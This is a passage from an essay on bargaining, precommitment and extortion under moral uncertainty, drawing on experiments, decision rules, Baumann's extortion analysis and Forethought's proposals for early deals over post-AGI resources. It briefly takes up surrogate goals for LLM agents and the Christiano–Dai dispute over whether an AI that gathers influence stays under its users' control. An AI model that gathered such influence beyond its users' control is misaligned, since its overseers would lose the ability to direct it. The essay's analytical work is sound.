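Responders still benefited from being able to commit. By the last round, they earned about 2.3 euros more than responders in the basic game, who earned about 3.6, while proposers earned about the same in all three versions. The gain came mostly from fewer failed deals. Pairs were more than 20 percentage points more likely to agree when commitments were available, and by the late rounds almost all of these pairs agreed.

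A simple taste for equal shares doesn't explain this, because proposers in the basic game demanded much more than half. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities fit better. A responder who commits to only half leaves the proposer with good options, and the proposer may reciprocate. Students who based their moral judgements on equal rights also tended to behave as this explanation predicts.

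The experiment gives some reason to doubt that people who can commit will use that advantage as fully as the theory predicts, but the stakes were small and the students could not lose their commitments by accident. A rival that looks only at consequences, like Kokotajlo's agents, would have committed to 10 euros. The result also depends on both sides having a similar idea of fairness, which an AI system or a hostile state might not share.

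### Rivals who believe in their demands

Some parties will not concede, even without a commitment device or concern for their reputation, because they would rather have no deal. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (Pei and Vairo, 2023) models a seller who would lose money by accepting the buyer's offer because it is below the cost of production. This seller can hold out credibly without making a modest demand to build a reputation, so it asks for the entire gain from trade.

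Convictions can have a similar effect. The February 2026 essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanatics by their absolute certainty, their division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and their willingness to use any means. They often hold sacred values, which they refuse to trade for anything else. If two parties both consider sovereignty over the same holy site sacred, no division of it will satisfy both. A fanatic may see any compromise as a betrayal, so offering better terms may not help.

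The essay also argues that fanatics' threats are probably more credible than their promises. People have good reason to believe a fanatic who threatens to kill them for heresy, but less reason to believe one who promises to protect them in return for help, because they know the fanatic thinks they deserve punishment. The essay attributes the 1939 war between Finland and the Soviet Union partly to Finland's fear that the Soviets would follow one territorial demand with another. Two years later, Nazi Germany broke its non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union and invaded. These cases illustrate the argument, but they don't show whether fanatical governments break their promises more often than others do.

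If the argument is right, a believable threat may still fail to win a concession. Suppose a fanatical rival demands 80 units and promises to leave the deliberator the other 20. The deliberator thinks the rival has a 40 per cent chance of keeping its word and will otherwise come back and take everything. Accepting is then worth 8 units on average. If the deliberator expects to keep 12 units by refusing and defending itself, it should refuse, although it would have accepted the same offer from a rival it trusted.

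Committing to a minimum share is also less effective against a fanatic. A rival that considers the 80 units sacred may demand them even if it knows that the deliberator will refuse anything under 50, and then both get nothing. The deliberator's choice between holding out for 50 and taking the 20 therefore depends on how likely the rival is to be sincere.

That chance is hard to estimate. According to the essay, fanatical movements contain opportunists and people who merely conform, as well as true believers. As in Abreu and Gul's model, insincere people gain by appearing sincere, so a deliberator that gave in to every display of conviction would encourage more such displays. Even sincere convictions can give way. The essay describes surrender as almost unthinkable to the government of imperial Japan, which nevertheless surrendered in 1945 after the second atomic bomb.

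A deal may still be possible if the rival considers only some of the units sacred. Suppose it won't give up 30 of the 100 units but will bargain over the rest. A deliberator with no settled attachment to those 30 could give them up in return for most of the other 70, whereas a party that also considered them sacred could not. But the deliberator may later conclude that those 30 mattered most.

No such trade is available if the rival objects to the deliberation itself. The essay argues that fanatics want to lock in the values they already have, and that including them in a long reflection could make it less likely to succeed. Such a rival would see a proposal that both sides wait and think as a demand to give up its beliefs. The deliberator could offer the rival units, but of all the rival's promises, it would have least reason to trust a promise to leave it free to keep thinking.

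## Does moral uncertainty make an agent easier to coerce?

Moral uncertainty can make a deliberator easier or harder to coerce, depending mostly on the rule it uses to act on its uncertainty and on how much its rival knows. It may be easier to coerce because it can't rule out that whatever the rival threatens to destroy matters a great deal. It may be harder to coerce because the rival can't tell what would hurt it.

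### A small credence and a large threat

Suppose the deliberator plans to spend 100 units of money on concert halls. It has 0.9 credence in theory A, on which only human achievement matters, and 0.1 in theory B, on which only suffering matters, including that of fish. The early committer commits to poisoning a lake full of fish unless the deliberator hands over 50 units. Under theory A, paying is a loss of 50 and the poisoning is no loss. Under theory B, paying is no loss and the poisoning is a loss of 1,000.

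The best-known rule for acting on moral uncertainty is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, the average of how strongly each theory favours an option, weighted by the agent's credence in each theory. For the deliberator, refusing has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, while handing over 50 units has an expected loss of 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 0 = 45. The deliberator therefore hands them over, although an agent sure of theory A would not give up a single unit. The deliberator would even hand over all 100 units, for an expected loss of 90.

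Philosophers call a rule "fanatical" if it lets a tiny chance of an enormous stake outweigh a modest but certain gain. In an example from Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant's *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025), a donor is about to save a child's life by giving to a malaria charity. A second charity converts people to a religion that promises to save them from eternal damnation. The donor has almost no faith in this religion but accepts that, if it is true, saving a soul is astronomically more valuable than saving a life. If the donor maximises expected choiceworthiness, the money goes to the second charity. Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* objects that one small part of a person can "bully" the rest. According to *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023), a few theories the agent thinks unlikely may determine everything the agent does.

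The charity example involves no threats. A rival who makes threats can search the deliberator's less likely theories for one whose stakes are easy to raise. If the deliberator's credence in theory B were only one in a thousand, a threat to cause a loss of 50,000 units under that theory would still get the rival the 50 units.

Uncertainty doesn't always help the rival, though. The threat to the lake works on all of 100 deliberators like this one, but on only 10 of 100 agents with settled values if 90 of them hold theory A and 10 hold theory B. But if the poisoning is a loss of 400 under theory B instead of 1,000, each deliberator's expected loss from refusing is only 40, less than the 45 lost by paying. None of the deliberators pays, while the 10 settled believers in theory B still do.

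If the two theories don't measure costs on the same scale, an agent has to make them comparable before averaging. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (Lloyd, 2022) discusses one way to do this, which is to rescale each theory. If the rescaling gives both theories the same gap between paying and refusing, the average cost is 0.1 for refusing and 0.9 for paying, so the deliberator refuses.

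### Rules that ignore the size of the stakes

Under a rule called "my favourite theory", an agent acts on the moral theory it considers most probable. The deliberator considers theory A most probable, so it refuses to pay, however large the threat to the lake.

This protection depends on how the deliberator counts its theories. Suppose theory A turns out to have ten versions, which differ over what counts as human achievement, and the deliberator has 0.09 credence in each. Theory B, at 0.1, is now the favourite, so the deliberator pays. A variant called "my favourite option" avoids this by choosing the option that is most likely to be best. Refusing is best according to all ten versions of theory A, so the deliberator refuses again.

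Both rules can also make an agent easier to coerce. Suppose the deliberator's credence in theory B is 0.51. The threatened poisoning would be a loss of only 10 under theory B, and the rival demands something worth 1,000 under theory A and nothing under theory B. A deliberator following either rule would concede. One that maximises expected choiceworthiness would refuse, since refusing has an expected loss of 5.1 and conceding has an expected loss of 490. A rival that knows its victim follows one of the simpler rules therefore needs to threaten only a small loss under the leading theory, and can then demand anything that has no value under that theory.

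### Theories that bargain with each other

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose treating an agent's moral theories as parties to a bargain. Each theory has an imagined representative, who owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory. Representatives can spend their shares as their theories recommend, or sign contracts that benefit both sides. The disagreement outcome is what happens if they sign nothing and each acts alone.

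The representatives can't divide a choice between paying and refusing, so each gets a chance of making the decision instead. Theory B's representative has a 10 per cent chance and would pay. The two have nothing to trade, because anything that makes payment more likely is better by theory B and worse by theory A. So the deliberator pays with a probability of 0.1. In a second version of the approach, the deliberator takes whichever option has the highest chance of winning, and therefore refuses. The three philosophers leave open which version is better. One finds it plausible to randomise in life-and-death cases, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

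In either version, the rival gains nothing by threatening something worse. When the representatives can agree, the approach uses the Nash bargaining solution, which is the option with the largest product of their gains over the disagreement outcome. Multiplying one theory's stakes by ten multiplies all of these products by ten, so the choice stays the same.

The approach still takes some account of the fish. Suppose the deliberator could move them to another lake, which would be a loss of 2 by theory A and 50 by theory B. Without an agreement, theory A's representative expects to lose 5, from a 10 per cent chance of losing 50, and theory B's expects to lose 900. Both would rather move the fish. A deliberator that followed its favourite theory wouldn't accept even a loss of 2 to move them.

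Lloyd's closely related property-rights approach limits what a rival can extract by threat when the victim can hand over part of what is demanded. Theory B's representative owns 10 of the deliberator's 100 units and would give them all to save the lake. Theory A's representative owns 90 and would give none. The rival can therefore get only 10 units by threatening the lake, however terrible the threat, whereas it could get all 100 from an agent that maximised expected choiceworthiness. If it insists on 50, it gets nothing unless theory B's representative can borrow the other 40.

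Theory B's representative may be able to get 40 more units now, because Lloyd allows contracts about future choices. Suppose the deliberator will receive another 100 units in each of the next five years. Theory B's representative will own 50 of these in total and can promise some of them in exchange for the 40. If units are worth as much later as they are now, theory A's representative will accept any offer above 40 future units, and theory B's can offer up to 50. Lloyd's rule for sharing gains from trade sets the amount halfway, at 45. The rival gets its 50 units, but theory B provides them all by giving up later influence.

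The loan is risky for theory A's representative because the deliberator's credences may change. Lloyd holds that a decision-maker shouldn't be bound by "the dead hand" of credences it has given up. If the deliberator later loses most of its confidence in theory A, the representative loses most of its claim to repayment.

Trading can also reverse a refusal when the choice is all or nothing. Suppose the deliberator must also choose between two building sites, and theory A favours one by 1,000 while theory B favours the other by 20. If the representatives treat the two choices separately, theory A's representative expects to lose 5 over the lake and 100 over the site. If they bargain over both together, they can agree to pay the rival and build on theory A's site. Theory A then loses 50 instead of an expected 105, and theory B loses 20 instead of an expected 918, so the deliberator pays.

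The answer depends on how many choices the agent considers together, which the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that an agent should consider every plan it can decide on at the time. But a narrower view may be safer against a rival. In Schelling's example, two sides negotiate tariffs on cheese and cars. If one side's negotiators have no authority even to consider other goods, the other side can't win a concession by threatening to raise tariffs on those goods.

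All of these protections have a moral drawback. If theory B is true, the fish die for the sake of some concert halls. A defender of expected choiceworthiness can say that an agent who sees a one-in-ten chance of a disaster should make sacrifices to prevent it, whoever is causing it. Lloyd answers that nobody can compare the sizes of losses under different theories, so the poisoning isn't a greater loss than the concert halls on any shared scale. But MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord argue that such comparisons are often possible.

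### Threats that need a known target

A rival also has to decide whether a threat is worth making. Suppose that preparing a credible threat uses resources worth 20 to the rival, that a concession is worth 30 to it, and that the victim will concede if it cares about the target and not otherwise. If the victim certainly cares, the threat gains the rival 10. If there is only a 0.5 chance that the victim cares, the expected value of the concession is 15, which is less than the 20 used, so the rival does better not to make the threat. The threat is worth making only if the chance is more than two in three.

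This protection comes from the rival's uncertainty about the victim, not from the victim's uncertainty about its own values. Suppose the victim has 0.5 credence that the target matters, and the rival knows this and knows that the victim maximises expected choiceworthiness. Paying costs the victim 30 whichever theory is true. If losing the target would be a loss of 200 on the theory that it matters, the expected loss is 100, so the victim always pays and the rival earns 10. If it would be a loss of 40, the expected loss is 20 and the victim never pays. The rival can predict the victim's choice in both cases.

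A rival that doesn't know what matters to its victim can try to find out before making a threat. If it succeeds, it will make the threat half the time and earn 10 each time, so the information is worth up to 5 to it. It could also threaten two things at once. If a second target adds only 2 to the cost, and each target has an independent 0.5 chance of mattering, there is a 0.75 chance that at least one does. The threat then brings in 22.5 on average and costs 22.

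The rival can also threaten something that matters on any plausible moral theory, such as one of Rawls's primary goods, in which case the deliberator's uncertainty doesn't protect it. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) explores another defence, which is to give an agent an extra, harmless concern for rivals to threaten instead.

### What makes extortion pay

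The researcher Tobias Baumann examines the rival's calculation in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. In his example, Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can press a button that costs her $500 and destroys all of Bob's money, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. Baumann argues that extortion works well only when the threatener has much to gain compared with what it could lose, the victim has little to gain by refusing compared with what it could lose, and the threat would hurt the victim much more than the threatener.

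If Alice has committed herself to pressing the button when Bob refuses, her threat is worth making when the chance that he gives in is more than one in three. Baumann then gives Bob his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If Bob is certain to retaliate, a refusal costs Alice $2,500, and her threat is worth making only if the chance that he gives in is more than 71 per cent.

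A victim who doubts that the target matters gives less weight to the threatened harm. Suppose Alice's button destroys something other than money. Bob would value it at $10,000 if it mattered, but he has only 5 per cent credence that it does. His weighted loss is $500, so he won't pay $1,000 to prevent it. Alice would have to threaten more than twice the damage. Moral uncertainty therefore protects Bob fairly well if extra damage is difficult to threaten, and hardly at all if it is easy.

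Giving in to a threat can lose an agent more than the amount paid, because it may encourage other threats. Each time the deliberator pays to protect the lake, it loses 45 by its own weighting. If paying would bring two more such threats and refusing would prevent them, the deliberator would lose 135 by paying all three times and 100 by refusing. An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness would then refuse, which is one reason to adopt a rule against giving in to threats.

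Baumann suggests that rivals may hesitate to threaten values that many powerful parties share, because any of those parties might retaliate. A threat against a theory that the deliberator thinks unlikely and few others accept carries less of this risk. Baumann therefore particularly values a general disapproval of extortion, because it also protects people with unusual values.

Baumann also asks whether Bob would be safer if he were ten people with $1,000 each. If the ten reliably joined forces to punish anyone who threatened one of them, Alice would have less to gain from each threat and just as much to lose. Baumann isn't confident that splitting up would work, and thinks joining together might be better. The property-rights approach has some of the same effect within a single agent, because theory B's representative owns only 10 units for the rival to take. But that representative would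 also have only those 10 units to spend on retaliation, which limits how well it can deter threats unless theory A's representative has its own reasons to help.

### Ignorance as a defence

Schelling observed that a threat can't influence someone who never receives it or can't understand it. A kidnapper can't expect a ransom without a way to reach the victim's friends or relatives. Schelling suggests, as a "perhaps impractical" idea, that the law could confine all the friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred. Genuine ignorance may work better than pretended ignorance because it is more convincing.

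Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested whether people would choose ignorance to protect themselves. Pairs of students in Copenhagen divided 100 points by each naming a demand, and both got nothing if the demands added up to more than 100. One player demanded first. In one version, the second player could decide in advance not to see that demand, and the first player learned of this decision before choosing an amount. In theory, a first player whose demand will be seen can ask for almost everything, because the second does best to take what is left. If the first player knows the second won't see the demand, an even split is the obvious outcome.

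First players asked for an average of 63.3 points when the second player had chosen to look at the demand and 49.6 when the second player had refused. Second players earned 31.2 points when they looked and 46.3 when they refused. Fewer than 40 per cent refused at the start, but more than 85 per cent refused towards the end of the 15 rounds. Refusing helped only if the first player knew about it. In another version, where first players couldn't see the second player's decision, they asked for about 60 regardless, and second players earned 21.4 when they refused and 33.7 when they looked.

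These results support Schelling's claim about ignorance of a rival's demand. They are weaker evidence about ignorance of one's own values, since every player knew what the points were worth. The players also had 15 rounds to learn a move that most of them didn't make at first, while someone still deliberating may have only one chance.

*Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011) describes a 1982 study by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan in which negotiators made lower offers when they knew that their opponents didn't know the total at stake. A deliberator that doesn't know how much it values what is at stake could receive lower offers for the same reason if its rival has a better idea of that value.

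Conrads and Irlenbusch tested a third kind of ignorance, about what the other side stands to gain, in an experiment in Cologne. A proposer offered one of two divisions of money, and a responder could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Half the time, the division that was better for the proposer was bad for the responder. Of 16 responders, 11 accepted the bad division when the proposer knew it was bad, and 15 accepted it when the proposer had no way of knowing.

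In other versions, proposers could choose whether to find out. When responders knew that a proposer had chosen not to, 7 of 12 accepted the bad division, compared with 14 of 35 when the proposer had found out. When responders couldn't tell whether a proposer's ignorance was deliberate, 21 of 31 accepted from an ignorant proposer and 8 of 20 from an informed one. These groups are small, and the difference between 7 of 12 and 14 of 35 could easily be due to chance. But the pattern suggests that people resent a bad offer less when they aren't sure that the proposer meant it. A deliberator might benefit from this if it made an unreasonable demand without knowing it was unreasonable, but it would gain little against a rival that looks only at consequences.

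### Different kinds of indecision

Yudkowsky's Fred knows what he values but is mistaken about the boxes, so he is open to a simple trick. Suppose he thinks a box has an even chance of holding a diamond worth 100 to him, and a rival who knows the box is empty threatens to burn it. Fred would pay up to 50 to save it. His best defence is to look inside, which is much easier than resolving uncertainty about values.

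A morally uncertain deliberator is easiest to coerce when it maximises expected choiceworthiness, its rival knows its credences, and the rival can easily threaten greater harm. The deliberator may be able to change the first two conditions. Using a bargaining approach to moral uncertainty would limit how much an unlikely theory can influence its concessions, and keeping its credences private would force the rival to guess which threats would work. Secrecy is hard for a society that deliberates in public, because published opinion surveys could help a rival choose what to threaten.

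A party that can't rank the threatened harm against the concession is harder to exploit in small steps. If the rival slightly increases the threat or reduces the demand, the party may still be unable to choose, so the rival can't easily find the point where the party would give in. But if the party doesn't answer, the rival may treat its silence as a refusal. Indecision then protects the party only from rivals that recognise it before they commit.

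A group with no agreed way of making decisions has a similar defence when a rival demands its common funds, because nobody has the authority to hand them over, but its individual members are more exposed. Baumann warns that a rival may get away with threatening agents one at a time if they don't act together to punish it. A rival that can't extract money from the whole group could instead threaten the few members who care about the lake and demand their own savings or their votes. The other members would have to agree to defend a lake that most of them may not value.

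## Weighing leverage now against mistaken values later

A deliberator could try to escape its weak position by choosing its values today, working out what they require and binding itself to a demand. It would probably win more units this way than by waiting, but it would have a worse idea of what to do with them and might spend them on the wrong things.

### A model of the choice

Suppose that by fixing both its values and its demand now, the deliberator can win a share *s₁* of the 100 units. Its values are right with probability *p*. If they are wrong, it misdirects the units, which then keep only a fraction *m* of their worth. There is also a probability *q* that a rival binds itself to a conflicting demand at the same time, so that both get nothing. If the deliberator waits, it wins a smaller share, *s₀*, and uses it well. Committing now is better when

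(1 − q) × s₁ × (p + (1 − p) × m) > s₀

Suppose committing wins 60 units and waiting wins 20. The deliberator's present values have an even chance of being right, and units spent on mistaken values are worthless. With no risk of a clash, committing is worth 60 × 0.5 = 30, which beats waiting. If the risk of a clash is 0.4, committing is worth 18, and waiting is slightly better. The two options are equal when the risk is one in three.

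The answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. With a 0.4 risk of a clash, committing is better again if misdirected units keep more than a ninth of their worth. This could easily happen if the deliberator builds hospitals when it should have planted forests. But *m* can also be negative, because a society may use its share for something it later recognises as an atrocity. If misdirected units do half as much harm as well-used units do good, committing is worth only 15, even with no risk of a clash.

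The model also assumes that reflection always ends in the right values, which is optimistic. In a discussion under the AI researcher Paul Christiano's essay *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano guessed that poor deliberation would lose about 20 per cent of the future's potential value, half of it through mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid. Wei Dai thought the loss could easily exceed 50 per cent. Committing is worth 18 units in the model, while the 20 units won by waiting would be worth 16 on Christiano's guess and less than 10 if the loss exceeds 50 per cent. However, anyone who thinks long reflection usually goes wrong should also doubt that today's values have an even chance of being right, which makes committing look worse too.

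How much someone loses by waiting also depends on how long reflection takes. If AI systems could do centuries of thinking in a few months, rivals would have little time to get ahead. Stefan Torges of Forethought accepts that AI can speed up learning, but holds that it "cannot speed up becoming". If so, AI could quickly help someone like Yudkowsky's Fred, who only needs to learn which box holds the diamond, but it would be much less help to a person whose future wants depend on who they decide to become.

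### Fixing the share and leaving its use open

In this model, the deliberator wins 60 units because it binds itself to a demand, and choosing its values adds nothing to its leverage. It could therefore bind itself to demanding 60 and decide later what to use the units for. With a 0.4 risk of a clash, this has an expected value of 0.6 × 60 = 36, compared with 20 for waiting and 18 for committing to both a demand and a set of values now.

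The risk of a clash remains, and if it were above two in three, the deliberator would do better to wait. The deliberator may be able to reduce the risk by asking for less. If a demand for 50 units clashed only a tenth of the time, it would yield 45 on average.

The deliberator still needs some idea of how much worse getting nothing would be than getting 20 units. But this is a much smaller question than what to do with all 60, and the deliberator may be able to answer it early.

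Christiano had earlier described a more general form of this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an AI system with alien goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a matching strategy that would win them about as much "flexible influence", meaning power that can later serve many different ends. If so, people lose no leverage by waiting to decide what they want. Christiano's later essay suggests using this to separate deliberation from competition, with AI systems gathering influence for people who are still making up their minds. Christiano says he wrote about the strategy-stealing assumption as something to assume for the sake of argument, so it is not an established fact.

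### What economists have found about firms

Firms entering a new market face a similar choice. If one firm builds a large factory early, its rival may build a smaller one, since there will be less demand left to meet. But the first firm has to build before it knows its costs or how many customers there will be.

Spencer and Brander (1992), in *Pre-commitment and flexibility*, studied a firm that must build all of its capacity either early or later. According to Ruble (2016), in *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty*, they found that building early pays only if uncertainty isn't too large. Maggi (1996), in *Endogenous Leadership in a New Market*, let firms build part of their capacity early and add more later, which makes it best to build some capacity early under a much wider range of conditions. The main exception is when costs might rise so high that neither firm would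 produce anything.

Ruble's set-up, with different numbers, shows why. Two firms sell the same product, and its price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of items they make. The capacity to make one item costs $50 now and will cost either $30 or $70 next year, with equal chances.

- If both firms wait, each can expect a profit of about $322.
- If one firm builds capacity for 25 items now and can't add more, it can expect $312.50, so it would rather wait.
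- If it builds capacity for 15 items now and can add more later, it can expect about $328.

In the last case, the early capacity helps when costs rise to $70, because the rival then makes 7.5 items instead of 10. When costs fall to $30, the first firm regrets buying early, but it can still expand to match its rival. The gain over waiting is only $6, so flexibility is worth nearly as much as the early lead, though a firm that can build in stages need not give up either.

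A deliberator that fixes its share but leaves the use open also commits in part. It has an advantage over the firm, because the firm's early capacity might turn out to be a bad purchase, while the deliberator's 60 units are useful whether they go to forests or hospitals.

A party can also leave part of its demand open. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022) studied leaders who can commit only to a range of actions and choose the exact action later. When the possible actions divide into neighbouring ranges, the leader does no worse than with no commitment and no better than with full commitment. If this carries over to bargaining, a deliberator that can commit only to demanding "between 50 and 60" should still expect to gain something.

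Maggi also found that one of two identical firms may commit early while the other waits to see how the market develops. The early firm stays larger unless the market turns out to be highly profitable, in which case the two end up the same size. Waiting is therefore less dangerous when there is a lot left to win. In the 100-unit case, the total is fixed, so a deliberator that falls behind can't catch up.

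Rivals also limit how long uncertainty can justify waiting. Mason and Weeds (2009), in *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption*, compared an investor who has no competitors with one whose rival might invest first. As returns become more uncertain, the lone investor needs better prospects before it invests, and this threshold rises without limit, while the threshold for an investor with a rival eventually stops rising. Similarly, a deliberator with no rivals can wait as long as it has doubts, because *s₀* is as large as *s₁*. Once a rival might claim the units, the deliberator's doubts about its own values, even very serious ones, do not justify delaying its demand.

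### When the share and its use can't be separated

A deliberator can put off deciding how to use its share only if it doesn't mind what its rival does with the rest. Suppose the 100 units are land, and the rival plans to cover its part with fish farms. The deliberator hasn't decided whether the suffering of fish matters, but if it does, each unit of fish farms is as bad for the deliberator as losing 3 units of land. The deliberator can have 60 units and leave the rival free to farm the other 40, or it can have 30 units and a promise of no fish farms anywhere.

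If fish don't matter, the first deal is worth 60 and the second 30. If fish matter, the first is worth 60 − 120 = −60, and the second is still worth 30. A deliberator that weights these values by its credences should take the second deal if it has more than 0.25 credence that fish matter. It can't avoid the question by demanding a bigger share, because any land it leaves to the rival will become fish farms. The same problem arises whenever the dispute is about what anyone may do to some class of beings, such as animals, embryos or conscious machines.

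The deliberator only has to know whether its credence is above or below 0.25, so it doesn't need to settle the question completely. But it also has to estimate how bad the farms would be if fish mattered, which is a large part of what it wanted more time to think about. If it guesses wrong, it either gives up 30 units for nothing or allows something terrible.

The rival may also want a say in how the deliberator uses its own share. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future* warns that a majority could ban the things that matter most. It draws an analogy with the criminalisation of MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. On a hedonist view, where only pleasure and suffering matter, this may be a ban on some of the best goods money can buy. A deliberator that doesn't yet know what it will value can't tell which bans would hurt it. It should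 therefore demand the freedom to choose how to use its units, though it may have to accept fewer units in return.

Some values also make it easier to win resources. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a reply to Christiano, points out that it is easier to build AI systems and institutions for goals that are easy to check, and to coordinate around simple goals. People who want to stay alive and sane while they compete also have to spend resources on that. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that good values might lose to "locust-like" ones, which seek growth and power for their own sake.

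For example, suppose the deliberator has 60 units and the rival 40. The deliberator spends most of its income on its members' welfare, so its holdings grow at 2 per cent a year. The rival reinvests everything, grows at 5 per cent, and has more than the deliberator after 14 years. The deliberator's disadvantage comes from what it values, not from being undecided. If it were undecided about everything except keeping its members alive, it could save almost as much as the rival and would fall behind only when it started to spend.

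Dai raises a more basic objection in the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*. People make many mistakes in pursuing their long-term goals, such as failing to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. An AI system that defers to its users may have to defer to these mistakes too, while a rival AI system with fixed goals has no such handicap. Christiano replies that users needn't give detailed orders. They could ask a capable system to acquire influence that they can use later, and to keep them in control of it. They disagree mainly about whether a system can follow such a broad instruction and still be reliably under its users' control.

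### Deals that exist only while outcomes are uncertain

So far, the deliberator has won its share by committing before a rival does. It might also get a good share by agreement if it acts while neither side knows who will end up stronger. Tomasik argued in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) that rivals with different values can expect to gain by compromising instead of fighting for everything. Forethought, which compares such deals to insuring a house in its March 2026 paper, adds that the gain shrinks as the outcome becomes clearer.

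In the paper's main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Each has a 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take nearly everything. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Both governments have logarithmic utility, so every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them. Going from 1 unit to 10 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

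On this scale, 10,000 units are worth 4 and one unit is worth 0, so the gamble is worth 2 on average, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Each side should therefore accept any guaranteed share above 100 units, and an even split would give each of them 5,000. Together they need only 200 units to do as well as they would without a deal, which leaves 9,800 to share.

If one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the gain from a deal falls to 6,016 units. At 99 per cent, the gain is 879 units, and a deal must give nearly all of the units to the likely winner. Both sides will accept an even split only if each has at least about an 8 per cent chance of winning.

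Waiting reduces the gain from a deal even if neither side expects the odds to move in its favour. Suppose the odds are even today, and both sides know that in a year one of them will have a 90 per cent chance of winning, but not which one. Each still estimates its own chance at 50 per cent, but a deal today would create 9,800 units of gain and a deal next year only 6,016.

When the odds are already uneven, the weaker side usually has more reason to hurry, and the stronger side may prefer to hold out. Forethought argues that they should still agree early, because the weaker side can offer the stronger one a larger share of a gain that would otherwise be lost. A deliberator that expects to fall behind while it reflects is in the weaker side's position and has the most to offer at the start.

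The example depends heavily on logarithmic utility. A government that valued every unit equally would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units and have no reason to accept 5,000. A deliberator may not know which kind of government it will turn out to be. At even odds, it doesn't need to know, because with an even split it loses only half a unit if all units count equally and is fifty times better off if its utility is logarithmic. At odds of 80 to 20 in its favour, it would lose about 3,000 units by accepting an even split if all units count equally. A share of 8,000 would be about as good as the gamble on that view and much better on the logarithmic one. So the deliberator can sensibly ask for a guaranteed share equal to what it expects to win on average, before it decides how to value additional units.

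Forethought also considers deals about unanswered moral questions. Ava and Ben each have 50 units. A certain moral theory has a 10 per cent chance of turning out to be correct, in which case Ava thinks each unit can do a hundred times as much good. Ben values units equally either way. Ben agrees to give Ava all his units if the theory is correct, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it isn't. Ben's expected holding rises from 50 units to 50.4. The good Ava expects to do almost doubles, from 545 to about 1,040.

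Ava gains from this deal because she is undecided. Once the question is answered, one of them will have nothing to gain from trading. They need someone to judge the answer, and Forethought suggests an AI system that both of them trust. The deal makes Ava's reflection less reliable in one respect, because she will receive 50 units if the judge reaches a particular conclusion.

A world with two powers also has moral advantages over a world with one. Someone who is unsure which values are right should be reluctant to stake everything on one set. Two powers could also bargain later. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges between people with different moral views that leave both believing the world is better, or that they have better met their obligations. Such exchanges are impossible if one set of values controls everything.

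The deal between the two governments would be hard to enforce. Once one side is confident it can take everything, it gains by breaking its promise, and no higher authority can stop it. Forethought is more hopeful than not that both could find a way to bind themselves, perhaps with AI systems that carry out the terms.

One reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes*, a summary of the paper, proposed instead that the two countries jointly build a single superintelligent AI aligned to "the good". They would not have to divide the units, but they would have to agree on what "the good" means or trust the AI to find out. Another reader preferred an agreement not to build superintelligent AI until there is broad consensus on how to make it safe. This would not settle shares or values, but it would give both sides more time before waiting began to hurt them.

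### Deciding too early

Forethought's main worry about early deals is that people will make them before they are wise enough. It distinguishes such mistakes from fair bets that turn out badly. Insuring a house that never burns down is still a sensible purchase. But someone might sell their claim to future resources because they can't imagine wanting more than they have, and later see many good uses for them. That sale was a mistake even given what they could have known at the time.

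These mistakes may be hard to undo, especially if people can no longer earn back lost wealth by working. They may also favour people who are already powerful. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the nation's wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

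Forethought suggests several safeguards. Society could require people to pass a test of understanding before making a deal, although it would be difficult to agree on what to test. It could also limit how much anyone can commit, for example to 10 per cent of their future resources, which would cap both the loss from a bad decision and the gain from a good one.

Making only a small early deal may sacrifice less of the gain than it seems. If the two governments in the earlier example agreed only that the winner would hand over a tenth of its units, the winner would keep 9,000 and the loser would have about 1,000. With logarithmic utility, this is as good for each side as a guaranteed 3,000 units, thirty times the value of the gamble without a deal. A small early deal therefore gives a party that mainly fears ending up with almost nothing most of the protection of a large one.

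Deals could also include a clause that cancels them if they turn out to have been unwise. Courts already release people from contracts made under duress or based on certain mistakes, but not just because they were bad deals. Forethought suggests that the parties could let a future AI model decide whether the terms were unwise, judging only by what the parties could have known when they signed.

A clause like this makes a commitment less firm, because whichever side does badly will always have a reason to call the deal a mistake. But some unreliability may be tolerable. If the model had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly cancelling the even split and returning both governments to the original gamble, the deal would still be worth about 3,400 guaranteed units to each. The clause would do more damage if the eventual winner could influence the model, because the model would then cancel the deal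 in exactly the cases where the loser needed it.

Christiano likewise leans towards "paternalistic" limits on some kinds of binding commitments that AI might make easier, mainly because people could use them to lock in bad views. Forethought does not think any of its safeguards is foolproof, and favours gradually allowing the most promising deals.

It also suggests letting early deals settle who owns resources but not how the owners will use them. This would protect a deliberator from promising away choices that it doesn't yet understand. It would also rule out the bargain over fish farms, in which the deliberator gave up 30 units for a promise about the rival's land. Forethought proposes that society could separately restrict uses that others see as seriously wrong. But then society would have to decide whether to restrict fish farms, perhaps before it knows whether fish matter.

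## Fixing the rules of bargaining while values stay open

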